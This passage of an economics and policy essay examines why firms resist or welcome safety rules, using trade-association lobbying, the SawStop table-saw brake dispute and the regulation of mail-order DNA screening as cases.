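Much of this lobbying goes through trade associations, whose public position may be that of their most reluctant members. Suppose a rule would cost nine members of an association $1 million each, and the tenth $50 million because it would have to redesign all its products. The tenth company will press the association hard to oppose the rule, and may threaten to leave and stop paying dues. The other nine have little reason to argue, since they would also save money if the rule failed. So the association opposes the rule and dwells on the tenth company's problems in its statements.

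Cheit doubts that a similar idea holds in general for private safety standards, the technical rules that industries and testing organisations write for themselves. The idea is that the bodies writing these rules settle for the lowest common denominator, because they usually need broad agreement and fear losing participants. But many building codes and large retailers insist on the standards of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private testing organisation, so a manufacturer can't simply abandon them. Leaving a lobbying group is much easier, so the idea is more convincing for lobbying than for standards.

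The generator industry shows how far an industry's shared position can lag behind what one firm can do. Carbon monoxide from generator exhaust killed 849 people in the United States between 2005 and 2016. In 2007 lawyers for the leading manufacturers told the CPSC that it would be premature to require cleaner engines or automatic shutoffs. Then in 2016 one manufacturer, Techtronic Industries, announced a generator that emitted less carbon monoxide. That fall the CPSC voted 4 to 1 to propose a rule requiring lower emissions. The trade association responded by adding automatic shutoffs to its voluntary standard, which was cheaper than redesigning the engines, and the mandatory rule stalled.

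A company that already has a compliant product to sell may even benefit from a rule its rivals can't yet meet, so it has a reason to depart from the industry's position that the nine companies in the example lack. Until a company does so, outsiders can't easily tell whether an association is describing a typical member or the one worst placed to comply. This doubt applies to the $4,200 figure at the top of the carmakers' survey and to statements from the trade groups that represent AI developers.

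### Where the theory predicts too much

Most large companies do not lobby, though nearly all would if a few million dollars could reliably save an industry tens of millions a year. In *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2013) matched the financial records of 3,260 publicly traded American companies with federally required lobbying reports. Only 10% of the companies lobbied at any time between 1998 and 2006. Those that did had about four times the sales of the rest. Their median spending on lobbying was $164,000 a year and their average was $475,000.

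Kerr and colleagues found that a company that lobbied in one year had a 92% chance of lobbying in the next. Companies keep lobbying partly because large companies stay large, so the researchers used statistical models to account for size, research spending and other differences. Having lobbied the year before still raised the chance of lobbying by 65 percentage points in one model and 44 in another. They concluded that starting to lobby is expensive, since a company has to find lobbyists, teach them about its business and build relationships with officials.

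In 2004, a change in immigration law sharply lowered the limit on H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers. The share of firms lobbying on immigration rose from 6% in 2003 to 12% in 2004, according to the researchers' summary on VoxEU. Nearly all of the response came from companies that already lobbied on other issues. Companies that had never lobbied mostly did not start, even if they depended heavily on the visas.

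Large companies contest small costs partly because they already employ lobbyists, who can oppose one more rule for little more than the price of their time. The alarm for keyless cars, for example, would have cost the industry at most $500,000 a year. If carmakers had borne a fifth of that, they would have lost at most $100,000 a year between them. That is less than the median company that lobbies spends on lobbying in a year, and too little to justify setting up a lobbying operation from scratch.

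The study counts a company that only pays dues to a trade association as one that does not lobby, so the 10% figure understates how many firms have someone lobbying for them.

Another possibility is that political spending often achieves little. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) examined campaign contributions, which are separate from lobbying and much smaller in total. Sugar producers gave $192,000 in 1985 and kept a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. If the donations had bought the subsidy, the return would have been so large that other industries should have rushed to do the same. Yet 40% of the 500 largest American companies did not even have a committee for making contributions. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most donors give to take part in politics, not as an investment. Comparing the price of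 a campaign with the cost of a rule can be misleading in the same way, because it leaves out the chance of winning.

Supporters of costly rules are also stronger than the theory implies. Carrigan and Coglianese observe that business often fails to stop such rules, and that the consumer and environmental movements won many that industry opposed. People who have lost a relative in an accident are a small group with a very large stake, unlike the unknown victims of future accidents. Insurers are also few and large, and they pay for many of the injuries. But competition pushes them to pass on any savings as lower premiums, so they keep only part of the benefit of a safety rule, much as carmakers bear only part of its cost.

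Finally, many small costs cause no public fight. When Cheit was writing, UL had more than 500 safety standards in force, and private bodies had written virtually all the standards for gas and electric appliances. The CPSC had adopted only about a dozen product standards since 1973, yet most CPSC and OSHA rules ended up in court. The comparison is imperfect because the CPSC has to try voluntary standards first, so its mandatory rules tend to be the ones on which agreement has already failed. But UL's standards also add to the cost of each product, and manufacturers accept hundreds of them, so the cost per unit can't be the whole reason they take the government to court.

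## What firms fear besides the cost: liability, precedent, delay and loss of control

A firm that would pay almost nothing to comply with a rule can still have good reason to oppose it. The rule might expose the firm to lawsuits over products it has already sold, make costlier rules more likely, delay new products, or give outsiders a say in how the firm designs its products. When the official cost looks small, critics often assume one of these motives, usually liability, but this is only a guess unless we can say what we would expect to see if it were true.

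### Four reasons to fight a device that costs nothing

In much of the United States, a jury deciding whether a product was badly designed can consider whether a safer design was feasible. A company that starts using a new safety device shows that a safer design is feasible, and people hurt by its older products may then ask why those products didn't have the device. If this worry drives an industry's resistance, we would expect its lawyers to be involved early and firms to dislike a rival adopting the device almost as much as adopting it themselves. We would also expect many firms to drop their opposition in return for protection from suits over older products. If they kept fighting after those suits had already started, that would count against the explanation, because holding out would then protect them much less.

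The law already reduces this risk somewhat. American federal courts generally don't let an injured person use a safety improvement made after the injury to prove that the product was defective, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make improvements. But the rule doesn't cover improvements made before the injury, and it usually doesn't stop the injured person from pointing to a competitor's safer product.

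Firms may oppose a rule because they fear it will lead to others. Suppose a rule would cost a firm $1 million but would also raise the chance of a later $50 million rule from 10% to 20%. The added risk raises the firm's expected costs by $5 million, five times the cost of the first rule. This reasoning holds only if the first rule does make the later one more likely, for instance by giving the regulator a test method and a court victory to build on. If firms fear precedent, they should fight hardest over the first rule in a field, even a cheap one, and object less if legislators promise not to extend it. A firm that readily accepts other cheap rules in the same field probably isn't worried about precedent. The explanation is easy to misuse, since almost any rule could be called the first of its kind.

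Delay and uncertainty matter most when a firm can't sell a product until somebody approves it, or can't tell what will pass. An AI developer that has to wait for test results before releasing a model could face both problems. Firms that fear delay or uncertainty will probably ask for clearer tests and more time, as carmakers did over automatic braking, and drop most of their opposition once they get them. Firms that drag out the proceedings themselves are probably worried about something other than delay.

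Finally, a firm may accept a rule's goal but want to choose its own design or keep its methods secret. Objections to letting outside auditors examine an AI model can come from these motives. Such a firm should prefer a rule that sets a result over one that prescribes a device, and should most prefer a private standard that it helps write. If it fights just as hard when it can choose how to comply, control is not the main issue.

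Table saws are a good test of these explanations, because lawsuits brought out memos and testimony that companies normally keep to themselves.

### How the saw brake works

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes the wood into it by hand. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, wondered how fast the blade would have to stop to prevent a serious injury. Woodworkers typically feed wood at about a foot per second, so the blade would have to stop within about a hundredth of a second to keep the cut shallower than an eighth of an inch.

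His saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Unlike dry wood, a hand absorbs part of this signal when it touches the blade, and the saw then jams a block of aluminum into the teeth. Adler explained in *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* (2017) that the blade stops in less than five milliseconds. The user usually gets a small cut instead of losing a finger.

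Wet wood and metal can set off the brake because they also conduct electricity, and the owner then usually needs a new brake cartridge and blade. The brake also works less well if the hand is moving fast. Sometimes the blade catches the wood and throws it back at the user, which can pull a hand into the blade. The makers' trade group, the Power Tool Institute (2006), told the CPSC that the hand can then approach at up to 200 inches per second. At that speed, it would travel an inch in the five milliseconds the blade takes to stop.

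### The offer and the refusal

Gass and his partners founded SawStop and offered to license the brake to the large manufacturers for about 8% of the wholesale price of each saw. By mid-2001 Ryobi, Bosch and Black & Decker, or companies they later took over, were interested in using it on some of their saws. By June 2002 all of them had backed out, according to *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (2018), a decision by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in SawStop's later suit against them.

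Ryobi had come closest to licensing SawStop's brake. Salon's *Power tool industry too powerful to regulate?* (2013), an investigation by the news organisation FairWarning, reported that Ryobi sent SawStop a signed agreement in January 2002. The royalty was 3%, rising to up to 8% if the brake became widely used. Gass returned the agreement to have a small error corrected and never got it back. One Ryobi lawyer later said the company had lost interest during a corporate acquisition, and another said SawStop was asking too much.

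The Power Tool Institute gave the CPSC a longer list of reasons. SawStop had only a prototype, whose brake tended to go off in wet wood. Gass would not indemnify the manufacturers if the brake failed, and he wanted to own any improvements they made. These objections to the contract are reasonable. A company that had to finish the engineering, give away the results and pay for any failures might turn down the deal even if it wanted a safer saw. But the royalty can't have been prohibitive for everyone, since Ryobi had signed.

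In 2003, Gass petitioned the CPSC to require this kind of protection on every table saw, and in 2004 SawStop began selling its own saws. The standard the agency eventually proposed would have limited the cut to 3.5 millimeters when a test probe, standing in for a finger, approached the blade at one meter per second. The probe covers that distance in 3.5 milliseconds, about a third of the time Gass had first allowed himself.

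### A cost that was not small

The dispute over cost was mostly about small, portable bench saws. Their median price is about $250, according to the Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*. The table compares how much each side said the brake would add to the cost.

| Estimate for a bench saw | Added amount | Share of a $250 price |
|---|---|---|
| Gass, parts only (2013) | $55 | 22% |
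| Gass, increase in price (2010 trial) | less than $150 | less than 60% |
| CPSC, increase in retail price (2023) | $285 to $700 | 114% to 280% |
| Power Tool Institute, increase in cost | $900 to $1,000 | 360% to 400% |

Gass's $55 covers the cartridge, cables and some modified parts. The Institute objected that he had left out other new and strengthened components in SawStop's saws, and asked why he hadn't sold a cheap saw himself if it was so easy. But the Institute's figure is probably too high. SawStop now sells a bench saw starting at $899, while the Institute says comparable saws without the brake cost $150 to $400. Some of that gap of about $500 to $750 may reflect SawStop's lack of competition.

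Manufacturers would also have had to redesign their saws. The CPSC estimated that this would cost $100,000 to $700,000 per model, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CPSC seeks comments on its proposed safety standard addressing blade contact injuries* (2023). That is $10 to $70 a saw for a model that sells 10,000 before its next redesign, but at most $2.80 a saw for one that sells 250,000. The office, which represents small businesses within the US government, said in its *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) that the agency's analysis of the effect on small firms was deficient.

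The argument for indifference depends on the added cost being small, and here it is large. Even the inventor's lowest figure is 22% of the price of a typical bench saw, while the hypothetical $20 car part was less than 0.1% of the price of a car. Cost alone is reason enough for a company that sells saws for $150 to oppose a rule that could more than double their price.

### Was the brake worth the money?

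A large cost can still be worth paying. CPSC staff estimated in 2017 that table saws caused about 54,850 injuries a year that needed medical treatment, including roughly 11 amputations a day. They put the annual cost of these injuries at $4.06 billion, including $2.86 billion for pain and suffering. They expected the brake to prevent or reduce 70% to 90% of injuries from contact with the blade. They estimated that the rule would produce net benefits of $625 million to $2.3 billion a year. The Power Tool Institute cites an outside review that found a net loss of $388 million a year.

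Much depends on how many of the injuries happen on bench saws. A CPSC survey covering 2007 and 2008 attributed 10.5% to them. The agency later rejected that survey as unreliable, and its 2023 proposal used 60.9%. Suppose a bench saw lasts 7.5 years and the brake prevents 80% of the harm. With the Institute's count of 5.35 million bench saws in use and the CPSC's latest injury estimate of $3.91 billion a year, the brake would prevent about $2,700 of harm per saw if the 60.9% figure is right. That would justify even the Institute's $1,000. At 10.5% it would prevent only about $460, which is more than the low end of the CPSC's price range but well below the high end. (This assumes that injuries are equally costly on every kind of saw, and counts future injuries in full.)

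The manufacturers also argued that their voluntary standard was already working. Since 2007 they had sold millions of saws with a new modular blade guard, and a CPSC study in 2017 suggested that it reduced the risk of injury by about 85%. Yet ENR's *Safety Commission Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Rule* pointed out that national hospital data showed no fall in table saw injuries between 2010 and 2018. By 2018 most bench saws in use were probably new enough to have the guard, so either the guard helps less than the study suggested, or bench saws cause fewer of the injuries than the CPSC now believes. Adler favoured the first explanation, noting that users have to remove the guard for some cuts.

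They also warned that people who couldn't afford a table saw would use something more dangerous, such as a handheld circular saw turned upside down. The Institute doesn't estimate how many would do so, but the idea is plausible. In a statement attached to the CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023), Commissioner Richard Trumka, who supported the rule, said he had given up his table saw and made long cuts with a circular saw and homemade guides. He switched because table saws frightened him, not because of the price, but his example shows that the tools are partly interchangeable.

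The Institute's claim that SawStop owners are nearly five times as likely to touch the blade is less convincing. An early version of the claim compared every blade contact SawStop had heard of, many of them tiny cuts, with injuries on ordinary saws that sent people to an emergency room. Also, SawStop's only model at the time was a large workshop saw, which probably ran for many more hours a year than an ordinary saw.

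### What the lawsuits revealed

In 2005 Carlos Osorio, a floor installer, badly injured his hand while using his employer's $179 Ryobi saw without the guard. Gass testified at the trial, and the jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million even though it found him 35% at fault. Ryobi appealed, arguing that the brake would turn a light, cheap saw into a different product. The First Circuit upheld the award in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (2011). It held that a jury could balance the brake's extra cost and weight against the danger, and that a design could count as a feasible alternative even if nobody was using it at the time.

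About 150 people had sued by 2013, and about 70 of the cases had settled. Only two besides Osorio's had gone to trial. One ended in a hung jury and then a settlement, and Ryobi won the other. If all 150 cases had cost the manufacturers as much as Osorio's, the total would have been $225 million. The industry sold about 500,000 saws a year, so spread over eight years of sales, that is about $56 a saw before legal fees. Paying the claims was probably cheaper than fitting the brake to every saw, if the brake cost anywhere near what the CPSC estimated.

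Documents show that table-saw makers were worried about liability in 2002. In April, Bosch staff wrote in a memo that a competing technology that nearly eliminated amputations "will create a new and significant liability concern for our corporation". The minutes of the Power Tool Institute's product liability committee recorded that exposure had already increased because SawStop had shown its saw at a trade fair. David Peot, a former Ryobi executive, testified that if one company made its product safer, the others could be at a disadvantage in liability cases.

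This is good evidence that the companies feared lawsuits, but it doesn't prove that they turned down the license for that reason. The stronger claim is that they agreed to reject the brake together. In October 2001 members of the Institute voted to pool their test data and develop a rival device. SawStop alleged that they also agreed that either all of them would adopt its brake or none would, so that they could tell juries it wasn't viable. In *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015), the Fourth Circuit found the allegation plausible enough for the suit to continue. It ended the case in 2018 because SawStop had sued too late, so no court ever ruled on whether there had been a boycott.

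Trumka's 2023 view of the motive was also an inference. He noted that the technology existed and the big brands weren't using it, and concluded that they appeared to fear lawsuits over their other saws. The same facts would also fit a company that thought the brake too expensive or couldn't use it because of SawStop's patents.

### Patents and the fear of a mandated monopoly

The proposed standard specified the required result and let manufacturers choose the design. That choice is of little use if a competitor owns every practical design, and SawStop held more than 100 patents. Gass had told a newspaper in 2004 that it would be difficult to come up with anything the patents didn't cover.

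Adler did not think this was a serious obstacle. SawStop had promised to license the brake to anyone for at most 8% of the wholesale price once a rule took effect. CPSC staff estimated that the fee would add $37 to $57 to the price of a typical bench saw and $30 million to $35 million a year overall, far less than the injuries cost. But a few months later a German company, TTS Tooltechnic Systems, bought SawStop, and its chief executive told the agency in 2019 that it was no longer simple to say what a license would include. When the CPSC voted 3 to 1 for a revised proposal in October 2023, the dissenter, Peter Feldman, said the agency risked creating a monopoly without knowing the status of most of the patents.

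In February 2024 SawStop offered to give up a key patent, which runs until 2033, if the rule passed. The Institute stayed opposed. Loss of control could still have been its only objection, because the offer covered only one patent, and in May SawStop sued Felder, a manufacturer whose rival technology the CPSC had cited as an alternative. We can't tell whether the industry would have dropped its opposition if all the patents had been free.

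### The withdrawal

The CPSC spent 22 years on the petition. Its commissioners voted 2 to 1 in 2006 to start writing a rule, but the chairman resigned within days and the remaining two deadlocked. The agency formally began rulemaking in 2011, proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in 2023.

In May 2025 President Trump fired the three commissioners who had voted for the revised version. Feldman, by then acting chairman, announced in August that the agency was dropping the rule. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* quoted his objections to unnecessary costs, reduced competition and unfair advantages for foreign companies. The Federal Register notice (2025), effective September 29, contained no new analysis of injuries or costs and stated only that the agency no longer intended to issue the rule. An appeals court upheld the firings in September 2026, and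 a judge closed the commissioners' case on November 30, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026). The rule therefore failed because the commissioners changed, which is little evidence of whether the manufacturers' arguments were right.

### Which explanation fits best

Of these fears, delay fits the record least. The rule would not have required anyone to approve a saw before it went on sale, and manufacturers could keep selling their existing models as long as there was no rule. They did face some uncertainty about the deadline, since CPSC staff proposed three years to comply while Trumka suggested that 30 days might be enough.

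There is a little more evidence that firms feared setting a precedent. In its 2006 letter, the Power Tool Institute warned that Gass would be back year after year asking for mandates on other tools, and SawStop did have patents on similar brakes for band saws and circular saws. None of the tools covered by the same private standards committee had a mandatory federal standard, so a table saw rule would have been the first. But the Institute wrote the letter to persuade a regulator, and the internal documents made public in the lawsuits are about liability instead.

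Cost is enough to explain the opposition to a rule for bench saws, but not why the large manufacturers left the brake off their expensive models. Cabinet saws, the heavy kind in professional workshops, sell for $1,399 to $5,000 without a brake, and SawStop found plenty of buyers for saws with one at $2,999 and up. Liability is a plausible reason, because a company that sells one saw with a brake and another without would have to explain the difference to a jury. In later years, patents are an equally plausible reason, because SawStop had begun turning down offers to license its technology.

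Liability therefore probably mattered most around 2002, when manufacturers might still have kept the brake off the market by refusing it. After SawStop began selling saws and injured users began to sue, the price of bench saws and the patents explain the refusal better. Bosch's behaviour supports this. Bosch had worried about liability in its 2002 memo, but in 2015 it introduced its own bench saw, priced at $1,499, that sensed a finger and pulled the blade below the table. SawStop won an order blocking imports of the saw for infringing its patents. The companies later reached an agreement, but Bosch never resumed US sales.

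## When rivals escape the cost

The proposed table saw rule would have covered every table saw sold in the United States, but many rules leave some sellers out. In those cases, the second premise of the argument for indifference, that the cost falls on all competitors about equally, is false. A cost that would be a nuisance if everyone paid it can then become a serious loss for the sellers who have to pay it.

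### How a rival escapes

The most familiar way to escape a rule is to make the product in another country. Whether this works depends on what the rule regulates. The US braking standard applies to new cars sold in the country, so a carmaker can't avoid it by building them in Mexico. A rule about how firms make a product, such as a limit on factory smoke, usually applies only within the country, so importers can undercut the firms that obey it.

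Rules also exempt small firms, which gives firms near the size threshold a reason not to grow. Suppose the heater rule applied only to firms selling at least 100,000 heaters a year. A firm selling 99,999 would earn about $1 million and pay nothing for compliance. At 100,000, it would owe the costs in the earlier table and would have to sell about 141,000 heaters to earn as much as before. Unless it expected to grow that much, it would earn more by staying just under the threshold.

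A new firm may escape the cost for a while because nobody has noticed it. An inspector who works from a list of known manufacturers won't visit a seller that opened online last month. A rival can also sell a product that falls just outside the rule's definition. If the rule covered heaters of 1,000 watts or more, someone would probably make one of 990 watts.

Finally, a rival can break the rule. A firm that leaves the $1 switch out of 100,000 heaters a year saves $100,000 annually. If it has a 10% chance of being caught and the fine is $500,000, the expected penalty is only $50,000. Competitors that comply are no better off than if the law had exempted the firm.

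### A market in which only some firms pay

The model of a market in which every firm pays needs only a small change. Each firm still expands until its margin equals the number of units it sells. If the rule covers k of the n firms, the price rises by kt/(n + 1). An exempt firm simply earns that much more on each unit. A covered firm earns it too but has to pay t, so its margin shrinks. This gives:

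- sales of a covered firm: (a − c − t(n − k + 1))/(n + 1)
- sales of an exempt firm: (a − c + kt)/(n + 1)

Each firm's profit is again the square of its sales.

If the rule covers only one of two firms, with a − c at $100 and a cost of $2 per unit as before, the covered firm's sales fall from 33.3 units to 32. Its profit falls from $1,111 to $1,024, or about 8%, which is twice what it would lose if both firms paid. The exempt rival's profit rises about 4%, to $1,156. The price rises by only 67 cents because the rival takes some of the sales the covered firm loses.

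The effect is much stronger when there are more firms.

| Firms that pay the $2 | Change in a covered firm's profit | Change in an exempt firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | −8% | +4% |
| 2 of 2 | −4% | no exempt firms |
| 1 of 10 | −36% | +4% |
| 5 of 10 | −23% | +21% |
| 9 of 10 | −8% | +39% |
| 10 of 10 | −4% | no exempt firms |

A firm that is the only one of ten to pay $2 loses as much as it would if all ten had to pay $20. So whether its rivals also pay can matter more to a firm than the size of the cost. This also suggests a way to check why a company objects to a rule. If it objects because its rivals are exempt, it should drop most of its opposition once the rule covers them, even if its own cost stays the same.

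The model probably exaggerates the danger, because it assumes that buyers see no difference between firms' products. Suppose the heater maker has to fit the $1 switch and its rivals don't. If it keeps its price at $100, its profit on 100,000 heaters a year falls by $100,000. If it charges $101 instead, it still makes $10 on each heater, so it earns more than it would at $100 as long as fewer than 10% of its customers leave. A trusted brand might lose only 2%, which would reduce its profit by $20,000.

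Customers also stay because a product is better or because changing suppliers is a nuisance. Some will pay extra for the safety feature, as SawStop's customers did.

### Mail-order DNA

Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want. Almost all orders are harmless, but someone could order the genes of a dangerous virus. Many sellers therefore compare each order with a database of risky sequences. If they find a match, they check who the customer is and whether the customer has a good reason to want the DNA.

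Other sellers don't screen their orders. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) that its staff had a short piece of the Ebola virus genome delivered to their shared office without being asked any questions. Screening is also hard to enforce at a border, because a strand of DNA looks the same whether or not anyone checked the order. An AI model downloaded from abroad presents a similar difficulty.

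Nobody knows how many orders go unchecked. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), which argues for mandatory screening, gives an expert estimate of 20%. This may simply be the remainder implied by an old industry claim that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who promise to screen, have about 80% of the market. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) traces that claim to 2009 and notes that nobody has verified it. RAND also cites a map of about 1,000 companies in 81 countries, of which 69 are known to screen and 16 are known not to. The practices of the rest are mostly unclear. Many of the 1,000 are presumably small, so the share of orders that go unchecked could be much lower than the share of companies that don't check.

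### What it costs to check an order

Checking the sequence is cheap, and free software can do it. Checking the customer takes longer, because someone may have to look up publications, confirm an employer and search sanctions lists. For DNA longer than 200 base pairs (the unit of DNA length), *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of £0.95 per order for the customer check. That is roughly ten times the cost of checking the sequence.

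One seller, GENEWIZ, advertises $0.07 per base pair on its page *Gene Synthesis & DNA Synthesis Services*. At that rate, a gene of 1,000 base pairs would cost about $70, and the customer check would add less than 2%.

The £0.95 appears to be an average over all orders, most of which never need a customer check. Orders that do need one cost much more. RAND assumed €100 for each flagged order, more than the price of the gene in the example, and expected sellers to flag between 0.5% and 4% of orders under a new law. That averages €0.50 to €4 for every order received. Some companies told RAND that they spend about $20 per flagged order, and IFP reports a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI system did the job at least as accurately for $1.18.

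When the US government revised its screening guidance, several respondents pointed out that the burden of screening had grown as DNA became cheaper, according to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*. Many of them also said the largest cost was paying experts to review false alarms. Most did not consider the burden excessive.

A legal requirement would cost more than the checks alone. RAND estimated that mandatory screening in the EU would raise the total cost of ordering DNA by about 20%, assuming sellers passed the full cost on to customers. This is more than ten times the figure for the customer check, partly because it includes the time researchers would spend on paperwork. RAND also assumed that legal reviews, monitoring and lost productivity would cost sellers about one to three times as much as the screening itself. RAND calls its cost estimates conservative, meaning the real costs may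 well be lower.

### Why sellers asked for a law

Most of the sellers RAND interviewed wanted screening to be mandatory. They said they could not compete with companies that didn't screen, or that screened and ignored the results. Jason Gammack, the chief executive of the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, makes the same complaint in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Gammack writes that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, and that a provider may win the order by skipping it.

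The two-firm example shows why such a company might want a law. A seller that already screens is in the position of the covered firm, with a profit of $1,024. If a law made its rival screen too, the seller's profit would rise to $1,067, although its own costs would be the same. The rival's profit would fall from $1,156 to $1,067. We should expect sellers that screen to ask for a law and sellers that don't to stay quiet or object.

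Sellers have other reasons too. Hovde and colleagues interviewed companies and their customers, and nearly all said the biggest burden of screening was not knowing how much was enough. A company that can't tell what its competitors do may be spending too much or too little, and a clear standard would settle the question. Gammack also worries that one provider's failure would damage the whole industry, and a company can do little to reduce that risk by screening its own orders more carefully.

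The companies that speak up are mostly those that already screen, so this support is less surprising than it looks. Even some of the sellers RAND interviewed feared that European rules would hold back innovation and weaken Europe's position in the market. Others thought that smaller companies with few orders or thin margins would need help. Several objected to screening very short pieces of DNA because it would produce more false alarms and delay orders for medical tests.

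According to IFP, the remaining sellers don't screen because they would pay for the checks while almost all of the benefit went to other people. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a weapon, and if someone did, investigators would struggle to trace the DNA to the company that made it.

### Where the rules stood in 2026

On November 5, 2026, the United States issued a policy that will require anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the rules. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA), verify its customers and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the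 rule can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Regulating the buyer addresses the problem of foreign sellers, because a supplier in another country also has to be certified if it wants these customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. This happened at least once under the earlier US rules. IFP spoke to a German company that had started using a better screening tool because its customers needed a compliant supplier to qualify for US grants.

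But the policy has several gaps. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, so a company that sells only to them can skip screening. In Wang's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, pointed out that someone could also evade screening by buying many pieces shorter than 50 base pairs from different suppliers and joining them together. In the same report, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, apply only to new ones. Many older machines are already in use, and the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back.

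Two bills in Congress would go further. The Senate's version, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. Neither bill had become law by mid-November, when NTI urged sponsors to merge them and aim for passage early in the next Congress. According to NTI, major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation that covers the whole US market. Gammack also prefers a federal law, since customers could easily avoid the state rule that California legislators were considering.

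Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024, the government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. In August 2026, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported that ministers were considering legislation, possibly by amending existing laws. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which was still under negotiation when RAND published its analysis in March 2026. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) notes that sellers in many poorer countries face no screening requirement, often because their governments have not yet considered the question.

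### How much business moves

No public figures show that sellers that screen lose many customers, though we would expect such a loss to appear in their sales. Some of the sellers RAND interviewed had noticed no effect on their business, while others thought that customers with tight deadlines would go elsewhere.

Researchers told Hovde and colleagues that American companies were sending more of their cheap bulk orders to China, and by early 2026 only one Chinese company had declared that it followed the US screening framework. This does not show that screening drove the orders away. If the checks add about 2% to the price, they can explain only a small part of a large price difference. In the specialised market for long or difficult sequences, the technical work costs so much more than screening that customers have little reason to seek out a supplier that doesn't screen.

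RAND predicted that a mandatory EU rule would reduce DNA orders placed in the EU by 0.6%. It reasoned that DNA usually makes up less than 1% of a research budget, so a 20% increase in the cost of ordering it would add at most 0.2% to the cost of research. RAND also estimated that the rule would be worth having unless it caused more than 11% of research to stop or leave. The 0.6% and 11% figures come from a model and interviews, and RAND treats the 11% as a rough guide.

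The prediction is also little help in estimating what a seller could lose if only some companies have to screen. A laboratory won't move from Munich to Singapore to save 0.2%, but it can order its DNA from another country in a few minutes. RAND assumed that the EU would penalise researchers who bought from foreign sellers that don't screen. Without that penalty, European sellers could lose many more orders than the estimate implies.

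Measurements of what firms have actually done come from studies of pollution rules, which economists have examined for decades. Rema Hanna's *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. Under the Clean Air Act, polluting factories face stricter rules in counties that fail to meet national air-quality standards. Firms in the same industry therefore faced different rules depending on where their factories were, so Hanna could compare them while controlling for differences between firms and for trends in each industry. The stricter rules led the affected multinationals to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%.

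These effects are real but smaller than they may sound. If a company had a fifth of its assets abroad, a 5.3% increase in those assets would equal about 1% of its total assets. Multinationals can also move production most easily, since they already have factories in other countries. And if the heavily regulated firms were mainly looking for weak rules, we might expect them to have favoured developing countries, but they did not.

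Other studies mostly show similar results. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed them in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017) and found that environmental rules can adversely affect trade, employment and factory location in the short run, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. But the effects were small compared with general trends in production. Firms also consider wages, transport and the skills of local workers when choosing a location, and the cost of complying with one rule is rarely the most important factor.

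Some industries can move a lot of their work abroad even when the average industry moves little. In 2009 the United States began applying a limit on airborne lead ten times stricter than the old one. Recycling car batteries releases lead, and Mexico's limit was much looser. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (2022), by Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen, found that American exports of used batteries to Mexico rose sharply. Mexican recycling plants increased their production, and the health of newborn babies living nearby got worse.

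Battery recycling had almost all the conditions that make rivals likely to escape the cost. Compliance was expensive, recycled lead is much the same whoever produces it, and the plants with looser rules were just across the border. Synthetic DNA is even easier to buy from abroad, but screening costs far less and customers care about quality and speed. Sellers of cheap, simple sequences are therefore the most vulnerable to rivals that don't screen, because they have the least to offer besides price.

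## When the cost keeps rivals out

A DNA seller that already screens its orders gains from a law that makes its competitors screen too. Some firms can gain even from a rule that raises their own costs, if it raises their competitors' costs more. For these firms, the compliance cost is a reason to support the rule, or at least to stay quiet while others fight it.

### Raising rivals' costs

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained the reasoning in their paper *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a rule raises every firm's cost per unit, but raises a large firm's cost less than its rivals'. The rivals charge more or sell less, so the market price rises. If the price rises by more than the large firm's cost per unit does, the firm earns more on each unit it sells.

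Raising rivals' costs is a safer way to profit at their expense than a price war. A firm that cuts its prices to ruin its rivals loses money at first and gets it back only if they leave and stay away. A firm that raises their costs can profit immediately, even if all of them stay in business.

The earlier model of a market with *n* firms shows how large the difference in cost has to be. If the rule adds a different amount to each firm's unit cost, a firm sells:

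(a − c − n × its own added cost + the sum of its rivals' added costs)/(n + 1)

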